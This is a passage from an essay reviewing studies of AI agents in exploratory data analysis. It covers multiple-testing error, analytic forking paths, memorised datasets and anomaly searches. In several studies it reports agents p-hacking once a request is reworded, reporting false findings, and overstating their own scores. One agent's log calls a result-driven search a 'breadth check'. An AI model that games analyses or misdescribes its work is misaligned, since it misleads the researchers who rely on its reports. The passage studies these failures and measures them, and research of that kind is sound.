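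The mathematical guarantee depends on a language model's judgement about what follows from what. Without the relevance check, errors on the interleukin-2 genes quadrupled. Even with the check, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accepted 78 percent of the false hypotheses about those genes. Huang and colleagues found that the most common cause of POPPER's failures was a misinterpreted p-value, at 36 percent. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

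POPPER also controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time, and Huang and colleagues leave the false discovery rate to future work. In a run of 500 hypotheses, of which 5 percent are true, POPPER would accept 16 true ones and about 48 false ones, so only a quarter of its leads would be real. The Bonferroni correction would raise the required total from 10 to 5,000, and many true hypotheses would never reach it.

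### Leads that someone will check anyway

Many analysts would say that exploration doesn't need to control errors, because a lead is only a suggestion that someone will check before believing. This is a good argument when checks are quick. Suppose again that establishing a true finding would be worth 100 days of a laboratory's work. If each check takes 5 days, following up all 44 uncorrected leads takes 220 days and yields findings worth 2,000 days, a net gain of 1,780. Following up only the 16 leads that the Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps at 20 percent takes 80 days and yields findings worth 1,300, a net gain of 1,220. The correction is a mistake here because it discards seven true leads to save 140 days of checking.

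If each check takes 50 days, checking the uncorrected list takes 2,200 days, which is 200 more than its findings are worth, while the corrected list still has a net gain of 500 days. The two lists do equally well at 25 days per check, a quarter of the value of a finding, and the uncorrected list does better when checks are shorter. Looking something up in an existing archive usually takes far less than 25 days, and a clinical trial may take much longer.

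A laboratory that has time to check only five leads needs a good ranking more than a cutoff. If it picks five of the 44 leads at random, two or three will be real. If it picks the five with the smallest p-values, nearly all will be real. AutoDiscovery ranks its leads by how surprising they are, which tends to move less reliable ones up the list.

The check also has to be strong enough to settle whether a lead is real. In METABRIC, the p-value for PDCD1 was 0.034. If that test had 80 percent power, a p-value of exactly 0.034 multiplies the odds that the effect is real by only about 4, compared with 16 if all we knew was that the p-value was under 0.05. The multiplier is smaller because a real effect would usually give a much smaller p-value than 0.034. A lead that started with a 46 percent chance of being real would end at about 76 percent. That is a good reason to stain some tumours, as the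 team did, but it leaves the question open.

### What AutoDiscovery and Kosmos do

The papers on AutoDiscovery and Kosmos describe no correction for multiple testing across a whole run, although either system may have added one since. AutoDiscovery's published instructions, settings and list of limitations don't mention one. Its instructions encourage the planner to analyse subsets of the data, which greatly increases the number of possible tests. AutoDiscovery also has no fixed p-value threshold, because a language model reads each output and judges whether the hypothesis is true.

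AutoDiscovery sometimes corrects for multiple testing within a single experiment. One sample output, on whether a gene variant alters the link between brain damage and mental test scores, lists p-values of 0.77 and 0.82, with what seem to be adjusted values of 0.82 for both. The Benjamini-Hochberg method gives those values if 0.82 is the largest p-value in the set. Extending the correction to the whole run looks easy, because the number of hypotheses tested is known. The software could collect the main p-value from each one and apply the method at the end. The result would be only approximate, since the agent chooses its hypotheses after seeing earlier results from the same table.

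Kosmos is inconsistent in correcting for multiple tests. In its search for proteins that affect scarring of the heart, it applied the Bonferroni correction with a threshold of 0.0000352, which implies about 1,420 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, that many tests would produce about 71 false positives if none of the proteins had an effect. The correction left 32 proteins, 31 of which were also on the human analysts' list. The protein SOD2 had a p-value of about 4 in ten trillion, so no reasonable correction would have removed it.

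Mitchener and colleagues report a much weaker result in the same terms in a study of type 2 diabetes. Kosmos examined a DNA variant that lowers the risk of the disease. Software had predicted that the variant disrupts the binding sites of 12 *transcription factors*, proteins that switch genes on and off. Kosmos searched several databases to see whether any of the 12 regulates the five genes near the variant. One of them, ATF3, had a p-value of 0.042, and Kosmos included it in its explanation of how the variant protects people. Even with one test for each factor, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance 40 percent of the time. The Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests is 0.0042. The team's follow-up evidence supports a role for SSR1, one of the nearby genes, but includes no test of ATF3.

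For two of the other findings, Mitchener and colleagues had Edison's data agent repeat each analysis five times on the original data, and told it which claim to test. All ten repeats supported the claims. Such repeats can expose a coding error, but they can't rule out a fluke in the data, because they all use the same data. The team's checks in other datasets are much better evidence.

Sargsyan reviewed four other well-known research systems (The AI Scientist, Agent Laboratory, Virtual Lab and Curie) and found that none of them corrects for the number of hypotheses it tests.

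## How an agent's analytic choices change what it finds

Corrections for multiple testing count the hypotheses an agent tests, but an agent can also test a single hypothesis in many ways. Suppose the question is whether immigration reduces public support for government welfare programmes, and the data (invented here) cover two countries:

| | Immigrants, 2006 | Immigrants, 2016 | Support, 2006 | Support, 2016 |
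|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 7% | 70% | 72% |
| Country B | 15% | 21% | 60% | 62% |

An analyst could defend at least three answers:

- Compare the two countries. B has more immigrants and 10 points less support in both years, so immigration seems to reduce support.
- Compare each country with its own past, because lasting differences in culture or wealth could explain the gap between them. Support rose in both countries as immigration rose, so immigration seems to increase support.
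- Compare the changes in the two countries, to allow for events that affected both. Support rose by 2 points in each, although the immigrant share rose three times as much in B, so immigration seems to make no difference.

In 2013 Gelman and fellow statistician Eric Loken named this problem the "garden of forking paths". It can arise even if the analyst runs a single test, because a p-value is reliable only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

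Competent people analyse the same data in different ways. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 29 research teams received one dataset and were asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief can influence an agent's analytic choices. They chose four effects that researchers dispute: those of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index.

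Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its prompt included a short paragraph stating a belief, such as a view for or against immigration. Every prompt also told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result. Twenty agents worked on each combination of topic and belief, for a total of 160 runs. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 models to report.

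On immigration, 42 human research teams with known views had already analysed the same survey data. The effects reported by teams on opposite sides differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The gap between the agents was 2.0 points, or 72 percent of the human gap. The agents' results also leaned towards their assigned beliefs on the other three topics.

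The agents' results differed far more in statistical significance than the human teams' results did. A *z-score* is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a score above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 0.05 level. The average gap in z-scores between opposing agents was between 4 and 6, depending on which of the study's figures is used, compared with 0.6 between opposing human teams. Each agent run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

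Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare support. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing results, 0.8 points apart, and that disagreement can only have come from the agents' choices.

### Exploration and selection

The logs show two ways in which the beliefs affected the results. One was through the agents' choices of what to try next. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions in the first round, and the gap widened in later rounds. For example, two agents found almost the same negative link between immigration and welfare support. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt recorded it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them, much like the step from the first comparison in the example above to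 the others.

The other was selection. On every question, the model an agent reported fitted its belief better than the average model in its last round.

The choice that mattered most in the immigration analyses was how to measure immigration. Some models used the *stock*, the immigrants already living in a country, and others the *flow*, the people arriving over a period. Using the stock cut the odds of a positive result to about a ninth, while using the flow raised them about fivefold. Agents given the pro-immigration prompt had about twice the odds of using the flow. A program given only the choices behind each model could predict quite accurately whether the model's result was positive or negative.

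Reviewers had little chance of noticing any of this. After another agent had repaired mistakes in the statistics, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86 percent). People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field then reviewed 40 of the analyses, three people to each, and a majority passed 31 (78 percent). These reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model but not the other 99. Their agreement was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so whether an analysis counts as defensible depends partly on who reviews it.

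### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose judging a result by its position among all the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. For immigration, they ran 60 agents with positive, negative or neutral prompts, logged every model, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. The *m-value* of a reported result is

*m* is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with a result at or below it and the share with a result at or above it.

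If 88 of the 4,392 analyses, or 2 percent, gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, *m* is 0.04. Unlike a p-value, which describes how results vary between samples under the same analysis, an m-value describes how they vary between analyses of the same data.

The middle 95 percent of the agents' analyses had z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative effect or a significantly positive one. Measured in units of the effect, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's confidence interval. More data would not have settled the question unless the analysts also agreed on a method.

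The human teams had reported 897 results, and 13.5 percent of them had an m-value under 0.05. If the teams had picked at random from the agents' analyses, about 5 percent would have been that low. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible. But about a fifth of the human results used types of model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because people and agents work differently. A low m-value also doesn't show that an analysis is wrong, since an expert may have a good reason for an unusual choice, and a common choice may be a mistake.

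The m-value also depends on which agents supply the results used for comparison. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* that adding a few agents with extreme anti-immigration prompts would make extreme anti-immigration results look ordinary.

### Which requests change the results

Assigned beliefs may have much less influence on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found almost the same gap as in the original. With two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the gap disappeared, and no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

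Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found no effect of a belief on the results. They used the same immigration question and told Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates barely moved. This test used newer AI models. It also did not make each agent choose one of 100 statistical models, so a belief had less opportunity to affect the result.

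Results can also vary when the prompt stays the same. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a routine analysis of public appointments in New Brunswick and ran each configuration ten times. The estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign, apparently because of small decisions in preparing the data, such as how to treat missing values. Most runs still found no significant relationship. The models wrote their code without seeing its output, so the results may not apply to agents that inspect and revise their work.

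*P-hacking* means trying analyses until one produces a small enough p-value. Bertran and colleagues tested how far a prompt can push agents towards it, using four models and three datasets, including the one on referees. Their prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for support. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those extremes, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs whose prompts encouraged a search and a little over a fifth of the others. These rejections narrowed the differences but didn't remove them.

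Agents sometimes refuse an explicit request to p-hack but comply when it is worded differently. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a February 2026 experiment in which Samuel Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents four published political science datasets with little or no effect to find. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the same search as a way to report uncertainty, they systematically tried alternative statistical models and reported inflated effects. The inflation was greater where the study design left more choices open.

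Claude Code complied when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it to select defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. It declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under a neutral prompt, though its estimates barely changed. Half of its written conclusions under the neutral prompt cited a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant, but only two did under the new prompt. Codex's verdicts barely changed, with 3 supportive runs under the neutral prompt and 5 under the new one.

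A much milder request was enough to produce false findings with the newest models. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a job programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54 percent of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna on 98 percent. If the 18 measurements were independent, at least one would have a p-value under 0.05 by chance in about 60 percent of datasets. The higher rates suggest that the agents also searched subgroups or alternative statistical models.

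### Replaying the agent

Most of these agents corrected for multiple testing somewhere in their reports, but they never gave the corrected p-value as their headline result. The size of the correction also depended on how many tests an agent happened to run. On a set of restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it analysed random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

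Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that does not need a count. Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its earlier work, so researchers can measure how strongly its choice of analysis depended on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, with a p-value of *p*.
2. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the agent's final code on each one. A sample is favourable if the code gives a p-value of *p* or less, and unfavourable otherwise.
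3. They give samples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often the copies choose the same analysis.

If the copies choose it on a share *a* of the favourable samples and a share *b* of the unfavourable ones, the corrected p-value is

*p* × *a* ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*].

If there is no real effect, a fraction *p* of all datasets would give a p-value this small. The agent would report the analysis on a share *a* of those datasets and on a share *b* of the rest. The formula therefore gives the proportion of reported analyses that would have a p-value this small. An agent that always runs the same analysis has equal *a* and *b*, so its p-value stays the same.

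Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on the immigration survey. In their prompt, a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent tested six outcomes and reported a *negative* effect on one, with a p-value of 0.0123, because that outcome had "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, the agent described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Fresh copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so *a* is 0.158 and *b* is 0.064. The corrected p-value is 0.030, about 2.4 times the original.

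This result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, because many other agents got estimates just as negative. The two methods detect different problems. This agent ignored the political slant of its prompt and reached a fairly typical result, but it was still more likely to report the analysis when the numbers looked good.

How much an agent chooses its analysis based on the result varies with the task as well as the model. On a classic study of minimum wages and restaurant jobs, correcting for this selection raised GPT-6-Luna's p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed no correction on that study because its choice did not depend on the result, but it had often reported false findings in the simulated job programme.

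In the simulations with no real effects, the correction reduced the share of GPT-6-Luna's reports with false findings from 98 to 5 percent. On data from three published experiments, which the researchers had made sure contained no effect, it reduced the share from 97 to 6 percent. The correction also lowered power. When the researchers added an effect that a test planned in advance would detect 79 percent of the time, the corrected test detected an effect only 50 percent of the time.

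The method works poorly for the most open-ended searches, because copies of the agent have to choose the same analysis as the original reasonably often. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that a prompt like "find me something interesting" may not meet this condition. Even in their own simulations, no copy repeated the original analysis in 19 of 99 cases. The method also depends on the agent describing its analysis truthfully and on nobody rewriting the prompt after seeing results. It can be expensive too, since correcting one lead from the 500-hypothesis cancer run would mean repeating the entire run, perhaps hundreds of times, at roughly $100 each. Testing the lead on a second dataset, where one exists, is much cheaper.

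### What this means for leads

Asking an agent for leads is close to asking it for compelling findings, so it invites the kind of selection that Gunsilius and colleagues measured, even if the person asking has no preferred answer. An agent given a neutral description and no hypothesis is still under pressure to return something when it explores data.

An agent's default choices also affect what it finds. Alizadeh and colleagues found that, without being told which to do, Claude Code usually entered the stock and flow of immigrants into the same model, while Codex usually analysed them separately. In Miao and colleagues' data, an agent that looked only at the stock would usually report that immigration reduces support for welfare, while one that looked only at the flow would often report that it increases support. A scientist who received only one of these leads would not know that its direction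 depended largely on the choice of measure.

The description that a researcher writes for AutoDiscovery also frames its analysis. The oncologist's notes in the cancer study did the same, and may have steered the system towards patterns the oncologist already had in mind. Choices like these can most easily change marginal results. The p-value for PDCD1 in METABRIC was only a little under 0.05, and another equally reasonable way of grouping the tumours might have put it above.

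The wording of an agent's instructions can hide leads as well as create them. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of results and varied only the instructions. When they asked for brutal criticism of a genuine effect, 29 of 30 reports cast unwarranted doubt on it. When they asked for every possible sign of significance in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 reports instead overstated the evidence for no effect. Another language model scored the reports, so the exact figures are uncertain. A researcher who tells an agent to be harsh to avoid flukes may miss real findings.

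### Measuring the variation

The best defence of agents is that human analysts have the same weaknesses and are much harder to study. In the immigration experiment with people, the recorded choices of the 73 teams explained only a small part of the differences between their results. With an agent, researchers can change one word of the prompt, rerun it and keep every model it fits. The 60 runs behind the m-values cost about $100.

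These logs are more informative than the final reports. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (*ForkSCOPE*, 2026) used the agents' code to reconstruct the choices made in 204 of Bertran and colleagues' runs on the referee data. The written reports omitted about 7 to 9 percent of the decisions in the code. The choice of how to estimate standard errors influenced the verdict most, and a biologist reading a lead would be unlikely to ask about it.

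A scientist with a promising lead could rerun the analysis perhaps 20 times, with neutral and opposing prompts, to see how often the pattern appears and which choices make it disappear. These reruns cost little enough to do before any laboratory work. They can also be reassuring. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for the referee data and let them fill in the details, the results clustered around the team's own estimate.

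Reruns are useful only if the agents make different choices, and many researchers worry that AI will make everyone's analyses alike. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this by comparing 20 runs of each agent with 20 human teams. The human teams fitted 342 models, Codex 359 and Claude Code 1,058. Most of the agents' estimates were close to the human ones, but no agent's model was identical to any human model. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents were at least as diverse as the human teams.

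That conclusion is too favourable to Codex. Cui and Alexander also measured the similarity between pairs of models by dividing the number of choices both models made by the number that either made. The median was 0.70 between Codex's models, compared with about 0.45 between human models and between Claude Code's. Models from the two agents also resembled each other more than they resembled human ones. Claude Code limited its analysis to the same 13 countries as an earlier published study in half of its runs, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Rerunning an agent cannot show that a result depends on those countries if nearly every run uses them. Cui and Alexander recommend using AI models from at least two providers, which helps with the habits of one model but not with shared habits.

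## Why unfamiliar data is the hard case

Rerunning an agent can't expose a mistake that every run makes. Runs are most likely to share a mistake when the data are new to the model or when nobody has explained them. Data can be unfamiliar in three ways, and each leads to different errors.

The whole dataset may be unlike anything in the model's training, such as the first readings from a new type of detector. The model then has no reliable idea of what normal readings look like, and may assume they resemble those in the most similar subject it knows. An agent can only partly detect this problem, because it may notice a column name it doesn't recognise, but a familiar name won't alert it to an unfamiliar quantity.

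Some records may be unlike the rest of the dataset, as Bell Burnell's scruff was unlike the rest of the chart. These are usually the easiest to notice, because a short program can list the most extreme values. But the agent may then delete them, since analysts routinely remove outliers before fitting a model.

The data may also follow conventions that nobody told the agent about, such as codes for missing values, units, batches, or rules about who entered the sample. An agent can often spot a code when the value is impossible, like the zero heart rates in the pneumonia data. Batches are harder to spot. If a laboratory measured all its healthy samples on Monday and all its diseased ones on Tuesday, overnight drift in the machine would look like an effect of the disease, and no analysis of that table could separate the two.

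Sampling rules can be just as hard to see. Suppose that two unrelated diseases each affect a tenth of a town of 10,000 people, and that a hospital's table lists the 1,900 people who have at least one of them. Of the 1,000 with the first disease, 100 also have the second. The other 900 people in the table all have the second, because otherwise they wouldn't be listed. The first disease therefore seems to protect people from the second, even though the two are unrelated. An alert agent might notice that nobody in the table is free of both diseases, but that clue disappears if the hospital also lists some patients with other conditions.

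Yuksekgonul and Zou warn in *AI Agents for Data Science* that an agent without background knowledge of a dataset may make invalid assumptions about the dataset's biases. They add that when a task is ambiguous, language models often assume an answer instead of asking the user.

### Discovery or artefact

Discoveries and measurement artefacts are both unexpected results. To tell them apart, an agent needs to know how often real phenomena produce a result like the one it found, and how often the measurement process does. Someone who has used an instrument for years has a fair idea of both, but an agent working with new data has to guess.

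Suppose a sensor measures the oxygen in a lake once a day. The readings average 8.0 milligrams per litre for 200 days and 8.5 for the next 200, with a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout. The increase is ten times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. The readings rose because a technician recalibrated the sensor on day 201. Two agents receive the same readings, but only one receives the maintenance log.

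Suppose also that lakes like this one really change so abruptly about once in 20 years, or one day in 7,300, and that one recalibration in ten shifts the readings by this much. The agent with the log sees that the step falls on the day of a recalibration. The odds that the sensor changed and not the lake are 1/10 against 1/7,300, or 730 to 1. The agent without the log has to guess how often technicians recalibrate the sensor:

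| Assumed time between recalibrations | Odds |
|---|---|
| One year | 2 to 1 for an artefact |
| Two years | Even |
| Five years | 2.5 to 1 for a real change in the lake |

To reach a verdict, the agent has to guess at the habits of technicians it knows nothing about. Another thousand readings would let it measure the step more precisely but wouldn't make the cause any clearer.

Other columns might help. A second oxygen sensor that shows the same step would nearly rule out a recalibration of the first. If the table has only one sensor, the most useful thing the agent can do is report the date of the step and ask whether anyone touched the equipment that day. Language models tend not to ask such questions, though this one takes only a minute to answer.

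The log can also mislead. Technicians sometimes recalibrate a sensor because a real change in the lake has made its readings look strange. An agent with the log should still check whether the step in the readings began a few days before the recalibration entry.

### The ozone hole

In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply in the Antarctic spring. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, which had been measuring ozone since 1978, had recorded the same drop. According to a popular story, NASA missed the discovery because its computer threw the low readings away. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, teaching material from the Lawrence Hall of Science, still describes NASA's scientists telling the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

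The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace a version of the story that blamed statistical methods designed to resist outliers. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990) prints the reply he got from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters called the story a myth and traced it to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

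The software did flag the low readings as suspect, but it kept them. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, some of them bad, so the software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead. Nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add a technical reason for the flags. The software worked from 21 standard ozone profiles, which ran from 200 to 650 units, and couldn't reliably process values far outside that range.

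NASA's processing was running about nine months late, so the team reached the data for October 1983 in mid-1984. They noticed within hours that the number of flags had jumped. They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. They then compared its readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station's readings were about 300 units where the satellite's were below 180.

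The station's earlier readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but NASA's team learned this only later. The station's data for October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary of the low readings to a conference planned for the following August, but Farman's paper appeared before the conference took place.

Both accounts come from NASA scientists defending their own team, but they cite evidence that others can check, including the conference summary and a 1986 paper that retracted the South Pole figures. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, also concludes that the team noticed and investigated the flags. It adds that the satellite's readings were normal elsewhere, which made a faulty sensor a less convincing explanation.

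The expected-range check worked as NASA intended, but incorrect data from a trusted station delayed the discovery. The station's readings fit the expectations of scientists, who had predicted that global ozone would fall by only about 1 percent a decade. A careful agent with the same evidence might well have blamed the satellite too, since its readings conflicted with both the station's data and the theory.

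An agent could also miss a discovery because flagged readings were deleted, as in the popular but inaccurate story of the ozone hole. Datasets often reach analysts after someone has removed the flagged rows, and an agent that receives only the clean rows can't find what is missing. If it also receives the flagged rows, it should count them by date and place before dropping any, because a sudden rise in flagged readings was the first sign of the ozone hole.

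### What the model already expects

A language model's predictions about data come partly from datasets it was trained on. In *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), Bordt and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce tables from memory. Both had memorised the opening rows of every table in the test that had been public on the internet before 2021, and essentially all of some popular ones, such as the Titanic passenger list. They showed no sign of having memorised tables released after their training. A companion paper with the same main title found that memorisation can invalidate estimates of a model's performance. It also found that a model that has memorised only part of a table may still have learned how its columns relate.

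These models are old, but the problem probably remains, since larger models memorised more. An agent that does well on a famous dataset may do worse on a new one, which is one reason Jia and colleagues planted new patterns in the public tables they used for SleuthBench.

Column names also give models expectations about the data. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, had five models predict numbers in 20 scientific tables, six of which were released after the models' training. When the models were given five example rows, the correct names increased explained variation by about 34 percentage points. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns cut the gain to about 5 points, and names from an unrelated field made predictions worse. With 100 example rows, the correct names added only 4 points.

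Ma and colleagues then tested the models on data that contradicted what the column names implied. Doubling a beam's width halves how far it bends under a load, while doubling its depth cuts the bending to an eighth. The researchers invented data in which width and depth swapped roles, did the same for 11 other formulas, and scored the predictions from +1 (following the names) to −1 (following the data). After five contradictory examples, the average model scored −0.86 when the columns had neutral names and −0.24 when they had real ones. In a task on the strength of soil, the models followed the names even though every example contradicted them.

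As the number of contradictory examples approached 20, the influence of the names faded. This is sensible, but Ma and colleagues warn that new observations in science are often few, so a model with strong expectations may discount them. The models differed greatly in how much they relied on their expectations. Gemini 3 Flash gave them a weight of 0.81, where 1 means ignoring the examples, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them 0.04.

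The models in this study predicted directly from the prompt. An agent with thousands of rows can instead fit a regression, and column names don't affect the fit. But the names can still affect which regression the agent runs and whether it accepts an odd result.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models' expectations about whole laws. It gave nine models four observations from either the original or an altered version of each of 20 classic scientific laws. The models recovered the exact formula in 18 to 67 percent of attempts on the original laws, but never on the altered ones. They had less to remember about laws from 23 papers published between April and September 2026, and altering those laws lowered the success rate less, from 13–21 percent to 6–11 percent.

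Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws became a burden for the models, but their other results suggest a more specific explanation. When the models could choose between the original formula and the altered one, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered law in 97 percent of attempts. The stronger models therefore accepted evidence against a famous law but couldn't work out an unfamiliar replacement from four observations. Some altered laws may be too complicated for anyone to recover from so little data.

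Letting the models choose their own experiments helped the strongest ones. On altered versions of the recent laws, GPT-5.6 Sol's prediction score rose from 0.48 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. An agent exploring a finished table can't run experiments, so it is closer to the models that received four fixed observations.

Altering a known formula also makes a test only mildly unfamiliar. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that most such tests give the agent the relevant variables and so leave out the conceptual part of discovery. It puts agents in simulated worlds with hidden kinds of particle or extra dimensions.

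### Agents in the LHC Olympics

The best-documented search for anomalies by agents used simulated data from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021) describes a contest in which physicists developed methods on a practice dataset, then applied them to "black box" datasets that might or might not contain an unknown anomaly.

In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2025) removed the labels from the practice dataset and gave agents a part of it containing 121,352 ordinary collisions and 772 that produced an invented particle. Each of the 772 is hard to recognise by itself, but together they cluster around a mass of 3.5 TeV (trillion electronvolts).

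The agents scored every collision for how anomalous it looked. Diefenbacher and colleagues graded these scores by how much a cutoff could make the signal stand out, calculated as the share of signal kept divided by the square root of the share of background kept. A cutoff that keeps 40 percent of the signal and 1 percent of the background gives 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4.

Four OpenAI models each ran 16 times with the same prompt. The average grade rose from 1.3 for GPT-4o, which failed to complete most of its runs, to 3.4 for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for GPT-5. GPT-5's best runs scored about 15, comparable to the best human methods, but a few such runs raised its average considerably, and only nine of its 16 runs reported any signal.

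Some of the failures show how hard it is to judge an anomaly without knowing what to expect:

- GPT-4.1 usually concluded that there was no new particle. When the prompt stated that there was one and asked for its mass, the answers were scattered across the whole range.
- In a harder version, which covered all masses, one GPT-4.1 run achieved a grade of about 30, the best of all. The agent saw that most of its scores were close to 0.5 and concluded that there was nothing there. But only one collision in 1,000 came from the particle, so a good method should have scored nearly all of them close to 0.5.
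- One run reported that almost all the data was signal, because the agent had accidentally included the labels that separated the two samples. It realised that the result was implausible, but misidentified the cause and made the same mistake again.
- One successful run gave the particle's mass as 3.52 GeV, a thousand times too small, because the table didn't include units.

This was a fairly easy test. In the main version, the agents received only the range of masses that contained the signal and a clean sample of ordinary collisions for comparison. The data may also have been familiar to the models. In a published review of the paper by Diefenbacher and colleagues, the referee Gordon Watts noted that the models' training data may have included code from the contest. GPT-5 used a well-known technique from this literature in 12 of its 16 runs.

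In *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Liu and Gonski (2026) repeated the contest with eight newer models, giving each 30 minutes. Grades ranged from 0.20 to 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 1, and three models did worse than the team's own simple method. Some agents overestimated their own results by as much as 0.55. The best agent assumed that the supplied sample of ordinary collisions accurately represented the background, which Yue and colleagues warn would be unsafe if the simulation were wrong.

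The team then designed a search that the models could not have seen. Each of 12 hidden datasets contained zero, one or two new peaks, and the team deliberately supplied an imprecise simulation of the background. The team's own program scored 0.69, and only GPT-6.1 Sol beat it, with 0.78. On the familiar contest, five of the eight models had beaten the team's method. The team's methods for the two tasks may not be equally strong, so the comparison is only suggestive.

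Six of the eight agents' programs made no false claim on the datasets without a peak. The programs did much worse at finding real peaks. Five never reported a second peak where there were two, mostly because they looked for the strongest peak first and then for whatever was left. Several also assumed that the hidden peaks would be as narrow as those in the practice data, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol's program let the width vary.

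These results suggest that newer agents may be cautious enough on unfamiliar data but rely too much on the patterns they practised on. Such an agent would give a scientist few false leads, but its failure to report a pattern would not be evidence that there is nothing to find.

### Whether it helps to know less

Specialists' expectations can also make them overlook patterns that an agent without a field's assumptions might notice. Bell Burnell thought her own ignorance had helped her discover pulsars. But a language model learns a field's assumptions along with its literature, so it can analyse data without them only if someone hides what the data are about.

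In *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026), Claude received tables of 100 genes for each of four cancers and ranked the 20 most promising drug targets, once with the real gene names and once with codes such as "Gene_088". The two lists shared 84 percent of their genes on average, and both included the same number of targets of approved drugs.

Famous genes tended to rank higher when Claude could see their names. In colorectal cancer, KRAS moved from fifth to first, and Claude justified this with a fact about existing drugs that was not in the table. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, DPP8 had the strongest signal of its kind in the whole set, but it ranked third when Claude saw only a code and ninth when Claude saw its name. Names mattered most where the data were weakest. The rankings with and without names overlapped by 75 percent for glioblastoma and by 90 percent for a leukaemia with clear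 signals.

This is the most direct evidence that knowing less can help, but it is limited. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, and nobody has tested whether DPP8 is a good target. Cuccarese claims only that hiding names shows how much of an answer came from the data, not that it gives better results.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker support. The study gave 14 models 118 research problems, each with real data and a published formula to beat, after checking which formulas the models could write from memory. Models clearly beat the published formula in 36 percent of cases when none of them could recall it, and in 12 percent when all of them could. Remembering a formula may have discouraged the models from looking for a better one, but it is at least as likely that formulas become famous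 because they are hard to improve on.

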